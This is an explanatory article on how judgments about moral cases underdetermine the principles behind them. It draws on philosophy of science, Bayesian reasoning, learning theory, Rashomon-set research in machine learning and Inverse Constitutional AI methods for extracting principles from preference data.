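# Underdetermination of Moral Principles by Case Judgments

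## Verdicts, principles and why one does not fix the other

Judgments about particular cases underdetermine moral principles when they fit two or more incompatible sets of principles equally well. The same problem arises in science, where one body of observations may fit rival theories. In ethics, people's judgments about cases take the place of observations, and someone who knows all of the judgments may still not know which principles, if any, underlie them.

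A *verdict* is a judgment that an act in a particular case is permitted, forbidden or required, or that one option is better than another. A *principle set* is one or more general moral statements, along with any rule for weighing them, meant to yield verdicts on cases. *Extraction* means deriving a principle set from a collection of verdicts. People do this by hand or with a language model, an AI system that can read the verdicts and propose principles in ordinary English. The *fit* of a principle set is the percentage of the given verdicts that it reproduces.

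A set of moral principles, together with the facts of a case, implies a verdict, but the verdict doesn't imply that set of principles because other sets imply the same verdict.

People still extract principles from their judgments, partly to understand those judgments. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls started from what he called considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he wanted principles that would explain and extend these judgments as well as agree with them. Extending them is useful because a principle may apply to questions on which a person has no judgments yet, such as the ethics of generative AI (the encyclopedia's example). A newer reason to extract principles is to instruct AI systems.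 Developers can't supply a verdict for every situation a system will meet, so they write general principles. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models with a document of principles called a constitution. If developers extract such principles from people's verdicts, the system will act on whichever set they picked, including in cases that nobody judged.

### Four verdicts and three principle sets

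Suppose that someone gives verdicts on four acts. This person judges the first two permissible. A woman lies to a neighbour to borrow his car and drives a man with a failing heart to hospital, and a man breaks a promise to meet a friend because he stops to pull a child out of a river. The person judges the other two forbidden. A seller lies about a car's mileage to get a better price, and a landlord breaks a promise to hold a flat for a tenant because somebody else offers more rent. In these cases, the person permits lying and promise-breaking when they are done to save a life and forbids them when they are done for money.

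Here are three principle sets, each of a single principle:

- **A:** Lie or break a promise only if it does more good than harm.
- **B:** Lie or break a promise only if a life is at stake.
- **C:** Lie or break a promise only if the person wronged would accept it on reflection.

"Only if" has to mean "if and only if" here. On the weaker reading, the sets would forbid the lie for money but would never permit the lie that saves a life.

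All three sets reproduce all four verdicts, given some natural assumptions about the facts. The buyer and the tenant lose more than the seller and the landlord gain, so A forbids what was done to them. The neighbour and the friend would accept what was done to them once they learned the reason for it, and the buyer and the tenant would not, so C gives the same verdicts. Each set has a fit of 100%, compared with 50% for "never lie or break a promise".

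The assumptions affect which principles fit the verdict. If the woman had lied to someone who was trying to kill the patient, A and B would still permit the lie, but C would presumably forbid it, since the would-be killer would object. The one-line summary "permitted to save a life" omits a detail that C's fit depends on, so principles extracted from summaries can differ from those extracted from full descriptions.

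In a new case, someone can spare a thousand people a day's illness by lying to a stranger who would object even on reflection.

| Case | Verdict given | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lie to save a life | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Break a promise to save a life | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Lie for money | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
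| Break a promise for money | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Lie to the stranger to prevent the illness | none yet | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |

The stranger's case separates A from B and C, but not B from C. A case with two possible verdicts can sort the sets into at most two groups, so telling three sets apart takes at least two cases. The second case could be a lie that keeps a friend's surprise party secret, since no life is at stake and the friend would accept the lie afterwards.

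A, B and C each imply a definite answer about the stranger, so the problem does not come from vagueness. In the book *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, Baumann sets aside the familiar complaint that principles are too general to settle particular cases, and calls moral underdetermination its mirror image. The open question is whether judgments about cases settle which theory is correct. The problem would remain even if everyone accepted the four verdicts, because those verdicts would still fit A, B and C.

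### Two kinds of underdetermination

A and B are tied because the verdicts are few. This is *finite-sample underdetermination*. The two principles differ on some case not yet judged, so finding such a case and getting a verdict on it could break the tie.

Other rivals don't differ on any case at all. Consider a variant of A:

- **A\*:** Lie or break a promise only if a perfectly informed observer, who cares about nothing except the balance of good over harm, would approve.

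Whatever the case, the observer approves exactly when the act does more good than harm, so A and A\* always yield the same verdict. They may still conflict about the reason, because on A the lie is right because of its effects, and on A\* it is right because of the observer's approval. If both are meant as the ultimate explanation, at most one of them is correct. Two theories are *extensionally equivalent* when they yield the same verdict in every possible case, whatever reasons they give. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, defines a theory's extension as the set of verdicts it yields for every particular act, past, present and future. Moral philosophers have a general method, known as consequentializing, for constructing extensionally equivalent counterparts of existing theories.

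Considering more cases can't settle the choice between A and A\*. Anyone choosing between them has to appeal to something other than verdicts, such as simplicity or the quality of the explanation, or else decide that the choice doesn't matter. Whether it matters depends on the purpose. It matters to someone who wants to know why lying is wrong, but a developer who only needs an AI system to return the right verdicts can use either set, provided that the system applies both correctly.

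It is often hard to tell which kind of tie one is looking at, because two sets of principles that agree on ten thousand cases may agree everywhere or disagree on the next one. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, a later chapter of Baumann's book, discusses theories built by copying a rival's known verdicts. The crudest copy is a list of particular directives, which doesn't apply to new cases. (A list of the four verdicts above would fit them perfectly but imply nothing about the stranger.) A better copy uses general duties and rules for ranking them, but whoever wrote the rankings had familiar cases in mind. On an unforeseen case, such as Baumann's example of how to treat a conscious artificial intelligence, the copy may give a different answer from the original or no answer.

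Further verdicts can reduce finite-sample underdetermination by settling A against B, but they can't by themselves bring the number of fitting principle sets down to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the standard mathematical analogy, in which infinitely many curves pass through any finite collection of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many curves but leaves infinitely many others. It adds that nothing follows directly for science, where testing a theory is rarely a matter of drawing curves through points. The same caution applies to ethics. If an extractor considers only principle sets of under a hundred English words, there are finitely many candidates, and enough verdicts may leave only a few. But whoever runs the extraction chooses the hundred-word limit, and the verdicts don't support that choice.

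### Duhem, Quine, Goodman and Kripke

The French physicist Pierre Duhem stated the scientific version of the problem in its classic form in 1906. His first argument was that physicists cannot test a hypothesis in isolation. To predict anything from it, they must add other assumptions, for instance about how the instruments work, and when the prediction fails, any of these may be at fault. One of his examples was Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. The result favoured the wave theory. Duhem argued that it counted only against the whole set of propositions behind the failed prediction, and that physicists could have kept the claim that light consists of particles and changed another assumption.

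A defender of A can make the same move. Suppose the verdict on the stranger is "forbidden". A conflicts with this verdict only if we assume that a thousand days of illness outweigh one lie. The defender can keep A and reject that assumption by arguing that lies to strangers reduce trust and so do more harm than they seem to. In practice, one verdict rarely rules out a set of principles permanently, though it may make the set harder to defend.

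Duhem's second argument is closer to the example of A, B and C. Even cleanly refuting one theory doesn't prove its rival, because physicists can never be sure they have thought of every alternative. John Stuart Mill had made much the same point in the nineteenth century, writing that two conflicting hypotheses may both account for the known phenomena tolerably well, and that there are probably a thousand more that nobody is able to conceive. The Stanford encyclopedia calls this second problem contrastive underdetermination and the first holist underdetermination.

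Duhem confined his claims to physics. In 1951, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended them to everything people believe. He pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with the web, many adjustments will restore agreement, and a stubborn enough person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others, even if that means claiming to have hallucinated or revising logic. In *Underdetermination in Science*, a chapter that reviews this history, Baumann warns against speaking of a single "Duhem–Quine thesis", since the two men held quite different views about how far the problem reaches.

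Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", from 1955, concerns the step from past cases to future ones. Call a thing *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two claims conflict about emeralds that nobody examines before the date. Moral principles of this kind are easy to build. "Follow A in any case judged before 2040, and B in any other" reproduces all four verdicts.

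Nobody would propose that principle, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it without appealing to something beyond the verdicts. Its mention of a date looks suspicious, but Goodman pointed out that this depends on the vocabulary one starts with. To someone who grew up using "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" is the word whose definition needs a date.

In a 1982 book, Saul Kripke drew a related puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. In his example, a person has never added numbers as large as 57. All her past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke asked what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition all along, and argued that there is no such fact in her past answers or her mind. Unlike Goodman's riddle, which is about which generalisation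 to carry forward, Kripke's puzzle is about whether there was a definite rule in the first place. Asking people to state their principle therefore doesn't fully solve the problem for extraction. Even if the person who gave the four verdicts says she follows A, her past uses of the word "harm" are finite in number and fit more than one rule for what counts as harm.

As far as Baumann knows, the first explicit comparison between ethics and science appears in Dietrich and List's *What Matters and How it Matters* (2017). They represent a moral theory by which properties of the options matter and how those properties matter, and they observe that theories can differ in these respects and still recommend the same acts. A, B and C differ in which properties matter. For A it is the balance of good and harm, for B the presence of a threat to life, and for C acceptance by the person wronged.

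Baumann treats verdicts like scientific data only in the sense that a moral theory has to account for them. Verdicts needn't be more certain than general principles, and in reflective equilibrium, the method Rawls described, a person may revise either one to fit the other.

### What equal fit leaves to the prior

Two theories can fit the evidence equally well without being equally believable. In 1990, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan objected that his colleagues kept moving from the claim that deductive logic can't choose between two theories to the much stronger claim that no good reasoning can. Baumann's chapter on science gives the example of creationists who hold that God made the earth in 4004 BC and arranged it to look older. Their account is logically compatible with every fossil geologists have found, but scientists don't regard it as being as well confirmed as the view that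 the earth is much older. Similarly, the principle that switches from A to B in 2040 can fit our case judgments as well as its rival does without being equally believable.

Probability theory shows where the difference has to come from. Write V for the verdicts, and P(A) for the *prior* probability of A: how credible it is, before anyone looks at V, that A is the set behind the verdicts. P(A | V) is the *posterior* probability, how credible this is afterwards. Bayes' theorem gives

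P(A | V) / P(B | V) = [P(V | A) / P(V | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The first factor on the right is the ratio of the verdicts' probabilities under the two sets. If the verdicts are equally probable under A and B, that factor is 1, and the ratio of the posteriors equals the ratio of the priors. Any preference between A and B then comes from something other than the verdicts, which may be a taste for simple principles, a philosophical upbringing or, if a language model extracted the principles, the moral preferences it acquired in training.

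Whether equal fit means equal probability depends on how the person giving verdicts errs. Suppose she departs from her own principles at random in a share *e* of cases. A set of principles that reproduces *k* of her *n* verdicts then gives those verdicts the probability (1 − *e*)^*k* × *e*^(*n* − *k*). This depends only on the set's fit, so sets with equal fit give the verdicts equal probability. If she errs more often on hard cases than on easy ones, sets with equal fit can give the verdicts different probabilities. A set that misses an easy verdict gives them a lower probability than one that misses a hard verdict. A, B and C give the verdicts the same probability under either assumption, because they reproduce exactly the same four verdicts.

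Suppose the priors of A, B and C are 50%, 30% and 20%, with no other candidates, and *e* is 5%. The four verdicts leave these probabilities unchanged. The verdict on the stranger is then "forbidden", which lowers A to 5% and raises B to 57% and C to 38%. The ratio of B to C is still three to two, as it was in the priors.

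## Estimating how many principle sets fit the verdicts

The priors of A, B and C added up to 100%, so every other principle set had a prior of zero. Many of these sets fit the same four verdicts, and anyone can estimate how many before extracting any principles.

To do this, we can describe each case by features that are either present or absent. Five are enough for the lies and broken promises: a life is at stake, the act does more good than harm, the person wronged would accept it on reflection, the agent does it for money, and the act is a lie (rather than a broken promise). Cases that match on all five count as the same kind. With *n* features there are 2^*n* kinds, so five give 32.

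### Counting every assignment of verdicts

Suppose a person either permits or forbids each kind. (A third verdict, "required", would turn the outer 2 in the formulas below into a 3.) A full assignment gives one verdict for every kind. There are 2^(2^*n*) of these, or about 4.3 billion for five features. Each error-free verdict on a new kind rules out half of the assignments that were left, so after *m* distinct kinds the number remaining is

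2^(2^*n* − *m*).

The four verdicts in the example concern four different kinds out of 32, which leaves 2^28 assignments, about 268 million. If the person judges 20 kinds in total, 12 are still open and 2^12 = 4,096 assignments remain.

On each of the 12 unjudged kinds, 2,048 of these 4,096 assignments permit the act and 2,048 forbid it, because every assignment that permits it has a counterpart that differs only in forbidding it. Knowing the verdicts on 20 of the 32 kinds therefore gives no reason to expect one verdict rather than the other on the 21st, unless some assignments were more credible than others to begin with.

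The numbers grow quickly with more features. Ten features give 1,024 kinds of case. Someone who judged a thousand of them would leave 24 open, and about 16.8 million assignments of verdicts would still fit her judgments.

The formula overcounts principle sets because most assignments follow no pattern that anybody would call a principle. It also misses some distinct sets, since it counts A and A\*, the variant with the perfectly informed observer, as one because they give the same verdict on every kind.

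### Restricting the form of the principles

Suppose we count only rules that join required or excluded features with "and", such as "permitted if a life is at stake and the agent is not acting for money". Each rule can require, exclude or ignore each of the five features, so there are 3^5 = 243 rules. A, B and C are among them, since each requires one feature and ignores the other four.

A computer can check all 243 rules in an instant, and 15 of them fit the four verdicts. A rule that fits can't depend on whether the act is a lie or a broken promise, because the person permitted one of each. It can require any combination of the other four conditions (a life at stake, more good than harm, acceptance, no money motive), but it must require at least one, or it would permit everything. That leaves 15 combinations. Restricting the form of the principles therefore reduces the number of rivals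 from 268 million to 15.

The 15 rules still disagree on each of the 28 unjudged kinds, because at least one of the four conditions holds and at least one fails. A rule that imposes only one condition permits the act if that condition holds and forbids it if that condition fails.

The rules are no longer evenly split, though. When someone deceives the stranger to prevent a thousand days of illness, 3 of the 15 rules permit the lie and 12 forbid it. This majority depends on our having considered only rules that join features with "and". If we consider rules that join them with "or" instead, 15 rules again fit the four verdicts, but 12 permit the lie and 3 forbid it. The four verdicts don't favour either kind of rule, so the majority among the "and" rules doesn't show that the lie is probably forbidden.

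### How many verdicts a restricted class needs

Learning theory has a standard bound for any finite class of rules. Suppose the person follows some rule in the class and makes no mistakes, and cases come up at random. A rule that disagrees with hers on more than a share *ε* of cases matches *m* random verdicts with a probability below (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is itself below e^(−*εm*). If the class holds |H| rules, the probability that any such bad rule survives is at most |H| × e^(−*εm*). To keep this below *δ*, it is enough that

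*m* ≥ [ln |H| + ln(1/*δ*)] / *ε*.

For the 243 rules, 5% error and 95% confidence, this comes to (5.49 + 3.00) / 0.05, or about 170 verdicts. After 170 verdicts, one can be 95% confident that every rule that still fits agrees with hers on at least 95% of cases. Several rules may still fit, and two of them can disagree on as many as 10% of cases.

The bound of 170 verdicts is larger than the number of kinds of case, 32, because random draws repeat kinds and the bound has to hold however unevenly the kinds turn up. If all 32 were equally common, it would take about 130 draws on average to see every kind, and someone who chose the cases deliberately would need at most 32. The bound is more useful for comparing classes of rules. With ten features, it requires 280 verdicts if the rules are conjunctions and about 14,300 if any assignment of verdicts to kinds is possible. With twenty features, the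 figures are 500 and 14.5 million.

All of this assumes that the class contains the true rule. If the person permits an act whenever a life is at stake or the person wronged would accept it, no rule that joins conditions only with "and" will reproduce her verdicts in the long run, and the bound doesn't apply. People often restrict the class because they prefer simple principles, but that preference doesn't guarantee that the true rule is in it.

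This bound also requires the verdicts to be free of error, since a single error can eliminate the true rule. If she does make errors, a different bound applies, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average in a random sample is likely to differ from the true average. About 1,840 verdicts are enough to be 95% confident that the measured fit of each of the 243 rules is within five percentage points of its long-run value.

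Finally, the new cases must come from the same source as the old ones. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note that under this assumption, it shouldn't matter which of several equally complex and accurate models one picks. They think the assumption often fails outside benchmarks. It seems no more reliable in ethics, where people mostly judge familiar cases and then want principles for unfamiliar ones.

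### Noise and the Rashomon set

Because people make mistakes, it is better to keep every principle set that fits nearly as well as the best one. Rudin and colleagues define a *Rashomon set* as the models in a given class that perform about as well as the best. With a stated margin *r*, it contains every principle set *h* in the class for which

fit(*h*) ≥ best fit − *r*.

The margin should reflect how often the person errs. Suppose she gives 40 verdicts and slips at random in 5% of cases. The principles she actually follows then miss at least one verdict 87% of the time, so a margin of zero could easily exclude them in favour of a rival that happens to fit her slips. They miss four or fewer verdicts about 95% of the time, so a margin of four verdicts, or ten percentage points, keeps them in the set that often, provided they were in the class at all.

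Programs can list the whole Rashomon set for some simple classes of models. Rudin and colleagues describe one that does this for small decision trees, which resemble a set of moral rules because they reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. One such list, for a well-known dataset of criminal defendants, contains 1,365 trees.

The models in a Rashomon set can rely on quite different features. Rudin and colleagues trained seven types of model to predict who would default on a loan, and their average accuracy ranged only from 69.7% to 73.8%. One model relied most on the share of available credit that borrowers had used, while another, slightly more accurate, hardly relied on it. This matters because people who extract principles usually want to learn which features count.

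### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Having many rival principle sets may be harmless if they rarely disagree. Charles Marx, Flavio du Pin Calmon and Berk Ustun proposed two measures of this disagreement. Both compare members of the Rashomon set with a baseline, the principle set one would otherwise use, on a sample of cases. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one member gives a different verdict from the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of cases on which any single member disagrees with the baseline.

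Suppose the Rashomon set contains only A, B and C, and A is the baseline.

| New case | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lie to the stranger to prevent the illness | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Lie to keep a surprise party secret | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Lie to a would-be killer to protect a patient | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Break a promise to a friend out of laziness | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
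| Tell a forgiving friend a lie that does slightly more harm than good | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

B differs from A on two cases and C differs from A on three, so the discrepancy is 3/5, or 60%. At least one of them differs from A on every case except the lazy promise-breaker, so the ambiguity is 4/5, or 80%. Both figures are high because the principles tend to conflict on these cases. Over all 32 kinds, counted equally, the discrepancy is 50% and the ambiguity is 75%. Both measures depend on the choice of cases, so they are hard to interpret without a description of those cases.

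*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to models that output probabilities by counting a case only when the estimate changes by at least a chosen amount. It also interprets ambiguity as the share of cases a system would leave unanswered if it declined to answer whenever a competing model gave a conflicting answer.

In practice, an extractor (the language model that proposes and selects principles) will find only some of the principle sets that fit the verdicts. Repeating the extraction is one way to find more. Adding a missing set can raise ambiguity or discrepancy but can't lower either, so the values computed from the sets found are lower bounds for that sample of cases.

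### Equally accurate models that behave differently

The statistician Leo Breiman took the name "Rashomon" in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of a murder. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, quotes Breiman on "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate. D'Amour argues that the problem grew as models became more accurate, because the gains in accuracy came from searching ever more complex classes of model.

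In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, for example, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. They then tested whether the copies could tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on sentences like these ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

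D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same effect in several fields. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained a model several times, usually changing only the random seed, which fixes chance choices such as the network's starting weights. They checked that the copies scored about the same on the ordinary test, then gave them a "stress test" of behaviour that the ordinary test didn't measure.

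| Task | Copies | Ordinary test | Stress test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying photographs | 50 | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | On pixelated photographs, 19.7% accuracy, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Resolving pronouns | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | Correlation between the model's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation, 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings, 0.87 to 0.90 | The same gender correlation, 0.3 to 0.7 |

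On the two language tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to reliance on gender, so choosing the most accurate copy would not reliably have reduced that reliance. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. When they changed the recorded times and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the models' scores fell and varied more. In two copies that differed only in their seed, the changes reversed decisions mostly at different points in the records.

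The medical imaging results are more mixed. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. For a model of skin conditions, chance could easily explain the variation in three of the four skin types tested, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

An epidemic simulation in the same paper shows that models can fit the available data perfectly and still make very different predictions. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the daily transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. A *β* of 0.5 with a *D* of 5 gives the same growth rate as a *β* of 0.4 with a *D* of 10. Early data can't distinguish between such pairs of values, but D'Amour and colleagues show two pairs whose predicted peaks are orders of magnitude apart.

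Part of any measured spread in scores may come from the choice of test cases. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT. Across runs, the smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points over the population of cases it was drawn from. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs really did differ. Similarly, if someone compares extracted principle sets on 50 new cases, the differences in their scores will depend partly on which 50 she picked.

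These models are tiny by current standards, so their numbers shouldn't be applied to modern extractors. The experimental design is still useful because it holds fit constant and looks for disagreement elsewhere.

### Measuring and reducing multiplicity since 2025

Researchers now call this problem *multiplicity*. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) review 80 papers on it and argue that earlier definitions were too narrow, because most held the data and the type of model fixed and compared models on a single measure of error. They propose that two models belong to the same Rashomon set when, on every measure the developer cares about, they differ by no more than the margin chosen for that measure. For moral principles, one could require similar fit on easy and hard verdicts separately, which would exclude a set of principles that fits well overall but gets all the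 hard cases wrong.

Ganesh and colleagues also sort developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones. A random seed is arbitrary, and training several models with different seeds shows how much it matters. Conventional choices are harder to notice because everyone makes them, and they lead different developers to build similar models. Extraction carries the same risk. If ten teams use the same language model and a similar prompt, they may all extract the same principles even though many others also fit the verdicts.

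Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, provide a way to measure the effect of one such choice. They trained networks to forecast how much share prices would fluctuate, using four network designs and three optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training). In 59 of 66 comparisons between these combinations, a statistical test found no difference in average error. They then measured how far apart the forecasts were. In 11 of 12 comparisons between optimizers, with identical starting weights and the data in the same order, the forecasts diverged 1.3 to 7.8 times further than those from repeated runs of the same combination.

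So the choice of optimizer, which most developers treat as technical, had a larger effect than chance, even though it barely changed the error. The study covers only one forecasting task, with very noisy data, and in the twelfth comparison the optimizers differed no more than repeated runs did. But the same comparison would work for extraction. To show that the prompt matters, one would need to find more disagreement between two prompts than between two runs of the same prompt.

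More data from the same source may not reduce multiplicity if the rivals agree on nearly all of it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding criteria for choosing among the models that fit. In their hospital example, a model trained without the time of day performed as well on the ordinary test as one trained with it. Ganesh and colleagues warn that people can abuse this freedom to choose by searching the Rashomon set for a model that passes, for example, a fairness audit without being fair. Someone extracting principles could likewise keep searching until she found a set that fits both the verdicts and her own views.

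Another option is to average the models' outputs, as Breiman suggested. D'Amour accepts that this makes predictions more stable but doubts that averaging contradictory models usually gives the right answer. In experiments he ran with colleagues, the average sometimes did worse on stress tests than the best single model.

### What carries over to moral principles

Much of this applies directly to ethics. Ambiguity and discrepancy are especially convenient because they compare principle sets with each other, so using them doesn't require knowing which set is right.

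The counting is less secure, because there is no agreed class of moral principles to count. The figures for the example depend on its five features. Adding a sixth, such as whether the person wronged is a relative, gives 64 kinds of case, and twenty verdicts then leave about 17.6 trillion assignments instead of 4,096. Whether family ties matter may be what the extraction was supposed to find out, so settling the list of features in advance means settling part of the moral question. Principles in ordinary English are even harder to count, since a word like "harm" has several readings and two differently worded principles may be equivalent. An estimate of the number of rivals should therefore always come with a description of the class being counted.

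Moral principles also have no later ground truth to be checked against. A lender eventually finds out who defaulted, and everyone agrees that a pixelated photograph of a dog still shows a dog. The main check on moral principles is another verdict, and the person who gives it may be wrong or change her mind. The "true rule" in the finite-class bound can then only mean the rule behind her verdicts, and Kripke's puzzle gives some reason to doubt that there is a definite one. If a principle set predicts her next hundred verdicts, that is good evidence about how she judges, but someone who thinks she judges badly has no reason to adopt it.

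## Repeating the extraction to see how much it varies

The simplest way to look for rival sets of principles is to run the extraction again. If a second run on the same verdicts returns different principles that fit them equally well, the verdicts can't fully explain the first result. Finding out what else influenced it requires knowing how the extraction works.

### Inverse Constitutional AI, step by step

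In constitutional AI, developers write principles and a language model uses them to judge texts. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgments and look for the principles. Each of their verdicts ranks one text above another, usually two chatbot replies to the same request. They want the list *c* of at most *n* principles that maximises

agreement(*p*_o, *p*_M(*c*)),

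where *p*_o stands for the original verdicts and *p*_M(*c*) for the verdicts that a language model *M* gives after reading *c*. Agreement is the same thing as fit. *M* is the reader model, the language model that applies written principles to cases. Because the formula includes *M*, the best list for one reader model may not be the best for another.

The algorithm has five steps. In the first, the extractor takes one pair of texts at a time, along with the verdict, and generates principles that would explain the verdict. Given the landlord who broke his promise for a higher rent, it might generate "choose the option that keeps a promise" or "choose the option that causes the smaller loss". By default, it uses two prompts for each pair and generates several principles from each prompt. The principles depend on which verdicts are in the sample, how the prompts are worded and which language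 model is used. They also depend on chance, since language models usually choose each word at random from the likely ones. When Findeis and colleagues asked for only one principle per pair, with one neutral prompt, accuracy fell slightly.

The second step groups similar proposals. A program converts each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters. K-means usually starts from randomly chosen centres, so it can sort the same principles differently on different runs. If *k* is too small, good principles may never reach the testing stage.

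The third step keeps one randomly chosen principle from each cluster to remove duplicates, but principles with similar wording can have very different consequences. If "keep your promises" and "keep your promises unless a life is at stake" are in the same cluster, which one remains depends on chance.

In the fourth step, a reader model applies each remaining principle to each pair and votes for the first text, the second text or "not relevant". These votes are noisy. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had language models apply the same principles to the same pairs more than once. When a model found a principle relevant both times, it favoured the same text about 81% of the time. Because the principles were fixed, this figure doesn't directly measure how much repeated extraction varies, but the votes decide which principles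 survive.

The fifth step discards principles that don't help, along with any that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top *n*. A principle with 30 correct votes and 20 incorrect ones ranks above a principle with 9 correct votes and none incorrect. The 10% threshold could also be a problem in ethics. If fewer than a tenth of the verdicts concern threats to life, a principle about saving lives gets discarded, however well it explains those verdicts.

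Findeis and colleagues call the result a non-unique compression of the data and cite Breiman on the Rashomon effect. They also warn that malicious people could pick whichever list supports what they already believe about a demographic group.

They did repeat their extractions with six random seeds, but mainly to report the average accuracy and its spread. In their experiments on AlpacaEval, a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, each seed also drew a new sample of 65 verdicts, so the spread reflects both the choice of sample and the randomness in the algorithm.

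Their remarks on the content of the lists are informal. Some of the lists from AlpacaEval included a principle in favour of wordy or redundant replies, so whether someone learned of this bias could depend on which list she read. They also extracted lists for two groups of people in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots about values and controversial topics. One group's 30 verdicts pointed strongly to a preference for concise replies. The other group's 80 verdicts gave lists that often favoured more detail but varied more, so having more verdicts didn't guarantee more stable principles.

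### Later versions of the algorithm

The later steps choose among the first step's proposals without rewriting them. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, regard this as a bottleneck because many proposals are too specific. One principle from their test runs was to prefer the reply that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They changed the prompt to ask for more general principles, and in the third step they kept the principle nearest the centre of each cluster instead of one picked at random. In a second version, they grouped similar verdicts first and had the extractor propose a principle to explain three verdicts at once.

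On 500 held-out verdicts about which of two replies is less harmful, the original algorithm scored 60.65% and the two new versions scored 60.55% and 60.75%. A list of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 56.6%. Because that is only about four points lower, accuracy on these data is a poor guide to which principles are right. The changes helped more where the verdicts were clearer. On pairs that annotators had rated at least two points apart on a five-point scale, the original scored 71.2% and the second new version scored 76.2%.

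Clifford and colleagues tried a different fix, ICAI+. It tests proposed principles early on a small sample, discards the weak ones, and shows the extractor where the middling ones succeed and fail so that it can rewrite them. The rewritten principles often contain exceptions. One favours concrete details except when the user has asked for brevity, whereas the original algorithm had produced principles such as preferring "more specific hashtags". Although the principles changed a good deal, average accuracy across three datasets and six language models rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%, with margins of error of about two points.

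### Similar accuracy from different lists

In the same paper, Clifford and colleagues compared two extractors by running the original algorithm on 800 PRISM verdicts with DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and again with GPT-4o-mini, then testing both lists on 400 other verdicts. The DeepSeek list scored 65.7% and the GPT-4o-mini list 66.0%, a difference of about one verdict.

The lists are very different. Principles near the top of the DeepSeek list favour replies that express understanding of the user's concern, focus on relationships or fully embody a character's traits. The GPT-4o-mini list favours replies that invite the user to say more, suggest regular maintenance or give practical advice about cash flow.

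Clifford and colleagues picked these two runs because their accuracies matched closely. The comparison shows that extractions can fit equally well and still differ in content, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also can't show that the extractor caused the difference, because the models that tested and applied the principles changed too, and two runs with DeepSeek might have differed just as much.

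Neither list fits very well. Each gets about a third of the verdicts wrong, and guessing would get half wrong. The two lists could be wrong about completely different verdicts, so their accuracy alone doesn't show how often they agree, which could be anywhere from 32% to nearly 100% of the test pairs.

The comparison of selection rules is better controlled, because Clifford and colleagues could apply both rules to the same candidate principles. One was the original ranking by correct minus incorrect votes. The other was a "greedy" rule, which starts with an empty list and keeps adding whichever principle most improves the accuracy of a majority vote among those chosen so far. For the original algorithm, the average accuracies on held-out verdicts were:

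| How the list produces a verdict | Greedy rule | Ranking rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A language model reads the whole list | 64.5% | 64.1% |
| The principles take a majority vote | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| The most accurate relevant principle decides | 60.7% | 61.4% |

The margins of error are about two points, so these figures give no reason to prefer either rule. The greedy rule led on the training verdicts, by 70.5% to 66.8% under majority voting, but that advantage disappeared on new verdicts.

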